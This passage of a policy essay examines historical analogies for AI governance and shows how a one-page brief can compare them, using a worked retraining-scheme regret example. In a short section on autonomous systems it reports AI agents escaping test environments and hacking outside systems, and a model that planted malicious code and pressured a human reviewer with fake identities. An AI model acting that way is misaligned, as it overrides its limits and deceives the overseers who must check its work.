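Tooze also argues that historical analogies console people, because someone who is uncertain about the future reaches for a story with a known and usually bearable ending. The nuclear arms race, for instance, brings to mind a danger that governments managed. This claim is too general, since comparing swine flu to the 1918 pandemic alarmed officials. But it does point to a real weakness of the nuclear analogy. People who use it know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, and they can easily mistake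 that outcome for proof that the danger was always under control.

### Uranium, software and genes

Whether governments can control a technology depends largely on what people need to build it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compares four technologies in this respect.

| Technology | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Grave risks that states agree on, high costs, materials that governments can track | Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
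| The internet | No obvious danger at first, public funding, a culture of open sharing | Private bodies set the standards and can refuse a government's requests |
| Encryption | Some security risk, low costs, nothing physical to control | Export limits mostly collapsed after about two decades |
| Genetic engineering | Serious risks, low costs, a small research community with shared norms | Scientists observed a voluntary pause in the 1970s, but one of them broke later rules by editing human embryos |

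Vermeer concludes that different historical models would suit different kinds of AI. Controls like those on nuclear technology might work for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. The internet is a better model for AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer prefers shared norms like those in genetic engineering and treats encryption as a cautionary example.

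Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside the government used encryption. Then academics invented public key cryptography, which allows people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the research funding and failed. It then tried to use arms export rules, and warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that their meeting would violate those rules. After a public outcry, the agency began talks with universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited national security review of research.

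That agreement weakened as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption. The government still treated it as a munition and restricted its export. A 1996 report from the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years the government had lifted most of the restrictions. The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users obtained it anyway, and American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Some systems kept a weak "export-grade" option, which was still causing security problems in 2023.

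Nuclear technology and encryption suggest opposite answers about whether governments can limit who has the most powerful AI. The five-question check shows what the disagreement depends on.

| | Nuclear technology | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| **What does it predict?** | Governments can keep dangerous AI in few hands for decades by controlling advanced chips | Restrictions delay ordinary users, fail to stop determined ones and hurt domestic firms |
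| **What caused that outcome before?** | A bomb needs scarce material that is difficult to produce and possible to track | People could copy software and ideas cheaply, and foreign firms sold alternatives |
| **Is the cause present now?** | Partly: the most capable models need many advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers | Yes, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or someone steals them |
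| **Which difference would break the analogy?** | Dangerous models may come to need only ordinary computers, and hidden chips emit no radiation | A copied model may be of little use without a data centre to run it |
| **What observation would tell?** | Whether developers without access to controlled chips fall further behind | How soon a freely available model matches a restricted one |

Both analogies could be right at different times. Physics fixes the minimum amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb of a given design, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $6 in two years. The estimate covers using models, not training them, so it doesn't show that building a dangerous model will become equally cheap. But it does suggest that chip controls on any one ability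 would work only for a limited time. A two-year delay could still be useful if it gave hospitals and power companies time to prepare their defences.

### Accidents and hidden evidence

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it instead of the aviation regulator, so that pilots could admit mistakes with less fear of punishment.

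Such reports are useful because many crews fly similar aircraft along the same routes, so learning about one crew's narrow escape can save another. This is even more true of AI, since thousands of copies of an agent may share a fault. There are already incidents to learn from. According to Garton Ash, agents developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked into outside systems. Hatz describes a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report. A company would then find it harder to argue, after an embarrassing failure, that the failure didn't need to be reported.

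The aviation analogy is weakest for the largest risks. Airlines became safe over decades as investigators studied one crash after another. That method can't prevent a disaster that leaves nobody able to investigate, although reports of smaller failures might reveal some of its causes.

Reporting also fails if companies hide what they know. In the early 1950s, scientists at cigarette companies reviewed the evidence that smoking causes cancer, while the companies told the public that there was no proof. From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon produced accurate forecasts of global warming, which Exxon then questioned in public for years. In both cases, the companies had evidence that outsiders lacked, and publishing it would have threatened sales.

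*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses such cases from consumer products and energy to argue for a policy of "trust but verify", in which governments draw on the industry's expertise but have independent experts check its safety claims. The cause of the earlier concealment is at least partly present in AI, since the report finds that outsiders know too little about how AI companies acquire data, test models before release and keep them secure. It recommends third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

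Tobacco executives denied that smoking was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of existential risks from AI. Tooze notes that these warnings immediately raised suspicions that the companies wanted regulation to protect their own position. A company can still warn about future models while withholding bad test results for its current one.

A more serious difference is that AI companies may not have the crucial evidence. A court could learn what a tobacco company's scientists believed about cancer by reading its files, but nobody can determine from an AI company's files whether a model that hasn't been built yet will be safe. Rules against concealment would help with known faults, but someone would still have to research the unknown ones.

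### Can any precedent fit systems that act on their own?

Bombs, reactors and cigarettes do harm when people use them or fail to look after them. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal, so some people think no earlier technology is a useful guide. Garton Ash cites Hinton's argument that whatever goal people give an AI agent, it will conclude that acquiring power would help achieve it. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the human reviewer. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because uranium can't act to influence them.

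Zaidi and Dafoe likewise expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear weapons accidents, because bombs and power plants are not intelligent systems that adapt. This is a strong objection to any analogy about controlling the technology itself. Testers of a capable AI model have to consider that it may behave well only while someone is watching, a possibility that doesn't arise when testing a reactor.

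The objection is weaker against analogies about rivalry and institutions, because the people and organisations involved are still of familiar kinds. Companies still want profits, and governments still fear falling behind. Röhrlich adds that the founders of the nuclear order found the future of atomic energy as uncertain as policymakers find AI today. Most crises over nuclear proliferation were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, and governments had to negotiate it. That line was therefore less sharp than people often suggest when they contrast nuclear technology with AI.

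There are also precedents outside technology. Rulers have had to control generals, and owners have had to control managers, who had their own goals and knew more than the people supervising them. Garton Ash similarly likens AI agents to the agents of a ruthless foreign power. These cases fit deception and divided loyalty better than any machine does. But generals and spies have human abilities and need other people's cooperation, so the comparison would be least reliable for the systems that people worry about most, those far more capable than any human.

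If nothing in history resembles such systems, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe have to come from evidence about the systems themselves. The lack of a precedent doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely.

### Old institutions in new proposals

Many proposals for international oversight of AI adapt nuclear institutions. Under its statute, the IAEA must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for any military purpose. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and the treaty recognises their right to use nuclear energy peacefully.

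Hatz describes several versions for AI. Under "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out. "NPT+" would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI under agreed norms of use. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is a form of deterrence in which rivals can sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, so none tries to achieve dominance alone.

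| Proposal | Earlier model | What the model relied on | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "IAEA for AI" | IAEA, 1957 | Material that inspectors can measure | Software is harder to find and changes quickly |
| Chips for Peace | Atoms for Peace, 1953 | A technology that other states wanted and could not easily develop | Excluded states may build their own |
| NPT+ | NPT, 1968 | Superpowers with a shared interest in preventing further spread | Rivals have no shared idea of a stable balance |
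| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Mutual assured destruction | Weapons that could survive a first strike | A state may not notice a rival's breakthrough in time |

The last two proposals also face the problem that rivals may have less reason to limit AI than nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to such retaliation. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

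Copying an institution may also mean copying its side effects. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it produced much of the system that now restrains them. Röhrlich points out that it was also a bid for leadership. Something similar may be happening with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has launched with an appeal to the Global South. China's president, Xi Jinping, says that AI should always remain under human control, but a country that founds such a body can also expect to influence its rules.

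Another 2026 proposal resembles the 1970s pause in genetic engineering. Garton Ash reports that more than a thousand insiders at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. In the earlier case, leading biologists halted certain experiments until they understood the risks. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes the success to a small field with shared norms and a narrow technical question. A 2023 call for a pause in AI research lacked those conditions, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

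Many signatories of the 2026 letter do the work they want to slow down, an advantage that made the biologists' pause possible. But the biologists were not competing for trillions of dollars of investment, and their governments did not think the winner would dominate the world. Garton Ash expects these commercial and geopolitical rivalries to obstruct any collective slowdown.

Garton Ash also cites a Chatham House paper which argues that governments will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis. He fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not be enough. The aftermath of Hiroshima gives some support to that fear. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombings, and by then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear bombs.

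## How should analogies be put before a decision maker?

A minister who has to decide about AI may have only a few weeks and a page of advice. An adviser can use that page to show how far the past cases disagree, and whether the disagreement affects the choice. A one-page brief can do this in five parts:

1. the decision and its deadline
2. two or more analogies that lead to different advice
3. the difference most likely to break each analogy
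4. a numerical range for the probability on which the choice depends
5. signposts, with dates for reviewing the decision.

The decision comes first because it determines which analogies are relevant. In 1976, for example, the comparison with the 1918 pandemic was a good reason to make a vaccine but not to start using it. The third part comes from the five-question check, and the fifth part answers Alexander's question before anyone has a programme to defend.

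Researchers have tested some of these parts separately, mostly with probabilities or scenarios instead of historical analogies, so the case for combining them on one page is largely an inference.

### A choice between three retraining schemes

Suppose an employment ministry must choose a small, staged or large scheme to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. The staged scheme starts with few trainees but pays for the colleges and staff it would need to expand. The table shows the total cost of each scheme in billions, including benefits for people who can't find work. The figures in brackets show the regret, which is how much more a scheme costs than the best choice in hindsight. All the figures are illustrative.

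| Scheme | AI spreads slowly | Moderately | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 (0) | 6 (2) | 14 (10) | 10 |
| Staged | 3 (2) | 4 (0) | 8 (4) | 4 |
| Large | 7 (6) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 6 |

If AI spreads fast, the small scheme costs 14 and the large one 4, so a ministry that chose the small scheme would have a regret of 10. The staged scheme has the smallest maximum regret. A ministry with no idea of the probabilities could choose it for that reason, but by that rule it would choose the same scheme even if everyone agreed that fast spread was almost impossible.

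Probabilities allow a better comparison. Let the moderate case have a probability of 20% and the fast case a probability of p, which leaves 0.8 − p for the slow case. The average costs are then:

small: 1 × (0.8 − p) + 6 × 0.2 + 14p = 2 + 13p

staged: 3 × (0.8 − p) + 4 × 0.2 + 8p = 3.2 + 5p

large: 7 × (0.8 − p) + 5 × 0.2 + 4p = 6.6 − 3p

The staged scheme is the cheapest on average when p is between 15% and 42.5%. At 15% it costs the same as the small scheme (2 + 13p = 3.2 + 5p), and at 42.5% it costs the same as the large scheme (3.2 + 5p = 6.6 − 3p).

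The ministry therefore needs the analogies only to judge which side of these thresholds its estimate falls on. One official may put the chance of fast spread at 20% because factories took so long to reorganise around electric motors. Another may put it at 40% because a firm can start a thousand copies of an agent at once. Both should still choose the staged scheme. If one official says 5% and another says 60%, they need to argue about the analogies, because they should choose different schemes.

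Choosing the wrong scheme also costs little when the probability is near a threshold. If the true probability is 10%, the staged scheme costs 3.7 billion on average and the small one 3.3 billion, a difference of 0.4 billion.

The thresholds depend on the other inputs. They fall to 5% and 35% if the moderate case has a probability of 40% instead of 20%. An adviser should recalculate them for any input that people dispute.

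The finished brief might look like this, with illustrative figures and dates.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Choose a small, staged or large retraining scheme by 31 March 2027. If nobody decides, the present small scheme continues. |
| Analogy for a small scheme | Electric motors: factories took decades to reorganise, so workers had time to adjust. |
| Difference that would break it | Agents may fit into existing jobs without any reorganisation. |
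| Analogy for a large scheme | New hires: a capable person can start work in an office as it is, so agents could take over whole jobs within a few years. |
| Difference that would break it | Agents may remain unable to learn on the job or answer for mistakes. |
| Chance of fast spread | 25%, range 20% to 35%. The staged scheme is cheapest on average from 15% to 42.5%. |
| Review on 30 June 2027 | Raise the estimate if small employers now use agents almost as much as large ones. |
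| Review on 31 December 2027 | Lower it if most employers had to reorganise before agents could do a whole job. |

"Fast" also needs a definition that someone can check. The ministry might call the spread fast if, by the end of 2030, agents do most of the work in at least one occupation at more than 30% of employers.

### Planning when people dispute the forecast

Analysts at RAND use the same reasoning on a larger scale in a method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the best plan for it. That practice can lead to gridlock, when people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or overconfidence, when they choose a plan that works only if the forecast is right.

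In robust decision making, people start from a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Officials and analysts first agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. The analysts then run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions, and use statistics to find the conditions under which the plan succeeds or fails. Finally, the officials compare the trade-offs, or change the plan and start again.

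In 2007 RAND applied the method to a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which did not account for climate change. The plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 modelled futures, meaning that it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. The high costs came from three conditions combined: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of the climate on imported water than the agency expected. People who disagreed about the climate could still discuss what to do if all three occurred together.

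The analysts then kept the plan's early actions but added a review every five years, with corrective measures if the gap between supply and demand passed a set limit. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25.

These results come from a model, and RAND was assessing its own method. A plan that fails in 30 of 200 futures has a 15% chance of failing only if the futures are equally likely. But the example shows how much a plan can gain from scheduled reviews, even if nobody improves the forecast.

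An experiment gives some support to showing people several futures, although Lempert also co-wrote that study. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, mainly, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

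Focusing on the worst case can also mislead. An official who compared only the highest possible cost of each retraining scheme would choose the large one, which costs at most 7 billion, over the staged one, which can cost 8 billion. But the large scheme wastes 6 billion if AI spreads slowly. A brief that shows regrets as well as costs makes this waste easier to see.

### Numbers or words

Readers attach different probabilities to words like "possible" and "unlikely", which advisers often prefer to use when describing the chance of fast spread. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

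If an adviser expresses a probability in both words and numbers, the number should probably come first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". Readers gave most weight to whichever part came first, and those who saw the word first tended to think of extreme outcomes.

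A common objection is that numbers make a guess look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Some participants read, for example, that hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, while others read that the chance was 65%. They then rated their support for a rescue and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

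Numbers made some readers more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The online participants were also less willing to act when they saw numbers. But numbers made no clear difference to support for acting in another group of 208 officials, who read about three different operations. Caution is also not always right, and Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether readers had weighed the risks more carefully or just disliked acting on a number.

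In the same research, officials estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in numbers gave more extreme estimates than those who chose from seven phrases, and their error scores were 14% worse. The gap came mainly from the weakest estimators, and the better half of participants showed no significant difference. The researchers also cite evidence that an hour of training can noticeably reduce overconfidence. A ministry could therefore train its advisers briefly, have several of them estimate separately, and report the spread.

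Ranges can be hard to calculate with. Four experiments in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* had people average and multiply probabilities. They did better with single numbers than with words, but no better with ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 than with words. A minister who sees only "20% to 35%" is therefore unlikely to work out which scheme is cheapest. The adviser should do the arithmetic and print the thresholds and a best estimate beside the range.

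### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments with the public suggest that a vague warning damages trust more than a range does, though an adviser may fear that a wide range will make the minister distrust the whole page.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some also read that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". When the experiments were combined, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The researchers also tested different versions of an article on the BBC News website. Among the 1,531 readers who answered their questions,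 giving the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" alongside the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Those figures described the present, whereas a brief on AI is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2020 experiment in which 2,309 British adults saw either recent daily death figures for COVID-19 or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw its range, 371 to 1,081. Across recent figures and forecasts, giving a range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source. Saying only that the number was uncertain reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

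The evidence isn't unanimous. Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier study in which showing people a range of predicted COVID-19 deaths lowered their trust in scientists. These researchers also measured how members of the public felt about a number, whereas a minister has to act on it and may care more about who will take the blame.

The COVID-19 range came from statistical models, while a range of 20% to 35% for the spread of AI is based on judgement. The adviser should say briefly where the AI range came from, such as "the range of five advisers' separate estimates", so that nobody mistakes it for a statistical interval.

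### What should happen on the review date?

Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it. Retraining can wait for observed effects such as lost jobs or falling wages, as long as the government builds the capacity to provide it beforehand, because training programmes and changes to unemployment insurance take years to prepare.

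This condition matters for the staged scheme because its cost of 8 billion if AI spreads fast assumes that the ministry can expand quickly. If colleges had no spare teachers and the cost were 10 billion, the staged scheme would be cheapest only between 20% and 34%. The illustrative estimate of 20% to 35% would then start at the lower threshold and extend past the upper one. Before doing more work on the analogies, the ministry should find out how fast the colleges could grow.

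An early rise in adoption is a weak signpost because diffusion curves that end far apart can look almost the same in their first years. The two signposts in the specimen brief instead test the causes behind the analogies: how easily agents fit into a workplace and how much firms have to reorganise first.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. The water agency's automatic limit is more convincing because it concerned the shortage the agency wanted to prevent.

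A sensible compromise is to fix the date and the question but leave the response open. The ministry would have to meet on 30 June 2027, compare the survey with the brief, and write down a new probability. If that probability crossed a threshold, officials who wanted to keep the old scheme would have to explain why.

### Do several analogies paralyse a decision?

A minister who hears that AI is like both electric motors and new employees may conclude that nobody knows anything and postpone the decision. The finding that numbers made some officials more willing to wait gives this worry some support.

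The best evidence on the other side comes from people who judged real investments. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied workshops at American transport agencies, where executives and planners assessed projects such as roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and then heard how the projects fared in the others. Before the workshop and at the end, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were.

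In the workshop at a seaport, 70% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence was 81% both before and after. In a workshop at a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, again with no significant overall shift in confidence. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of investing, which would favour the staged scheme in the retraining example.

These results don't quite answer the objection. At the transport department, experts could answer "do not know", but the comparison includes only those who said yes or no both times, so it excludes anyone the scenarios left undecided. At the port, everyone had to say yes or no. There was also no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion with colleagues might have changed as many judgements without any scenarios.

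The brief can reduce the risk by setting a deadline and showing what happens if the minister does nothing. In the example, waiting is also a choice, because it keeps the small scheme, which has the largest possible regret. Kennedy's advisers considered several analogies during the missile crisis and still settled on a blockade within a week.

### Will advisers choose analogies that suit their policy?

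Some advisers will certainly use analogies to steer the decision maker. Donato adapts an old joke about politicians and statistics to say that they use history as a drunkard uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination". An adviser who wants a large scheme can make a strong case for comparing AI to a new hire and a weak one for comparing it to the electric motor, and the minister will appear to have had a choice.

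Stating probabilities as numbers makes it somewhat harder for an adviser to hint at a recommendation without making a claim that can be checked. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the opposite. An adviser who writes that fast spread is "a real possibility" has hinted at a large scheme without stating anything that could prove wrong. If the thresholds are stated, an adviser who recommends that scheme has to put the chance of fast spread above 42.5%, a figure that colleagues can challenge now and score later.

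The ministry can also divide the work among officials who favour different schemes. Each should write the entry for their own analogy, and an opponent should name the difference most likely to invalidate it. They should agree on the cases before anyone calculates the thresholds, for the same reason that forecasters should choose a reference class before they see its results. If everyone in the ministry wants the same scheme, someone from outside should write the opposing entry.

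Advisers can follow all of these rules and still choose cost assumptions that suit them. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors, including how much Congress would pay those owners. According to Lempert and colleagues, the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation, and Congress renewed it.

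The retraining brief could go wrong in the same way if its authors assumed that leaving workers untrained would cost the state nothing. The finance ministry would be well placed to check the cost table and report which single change would alter the decision, because it would pay for the scheme but doesn't run it.
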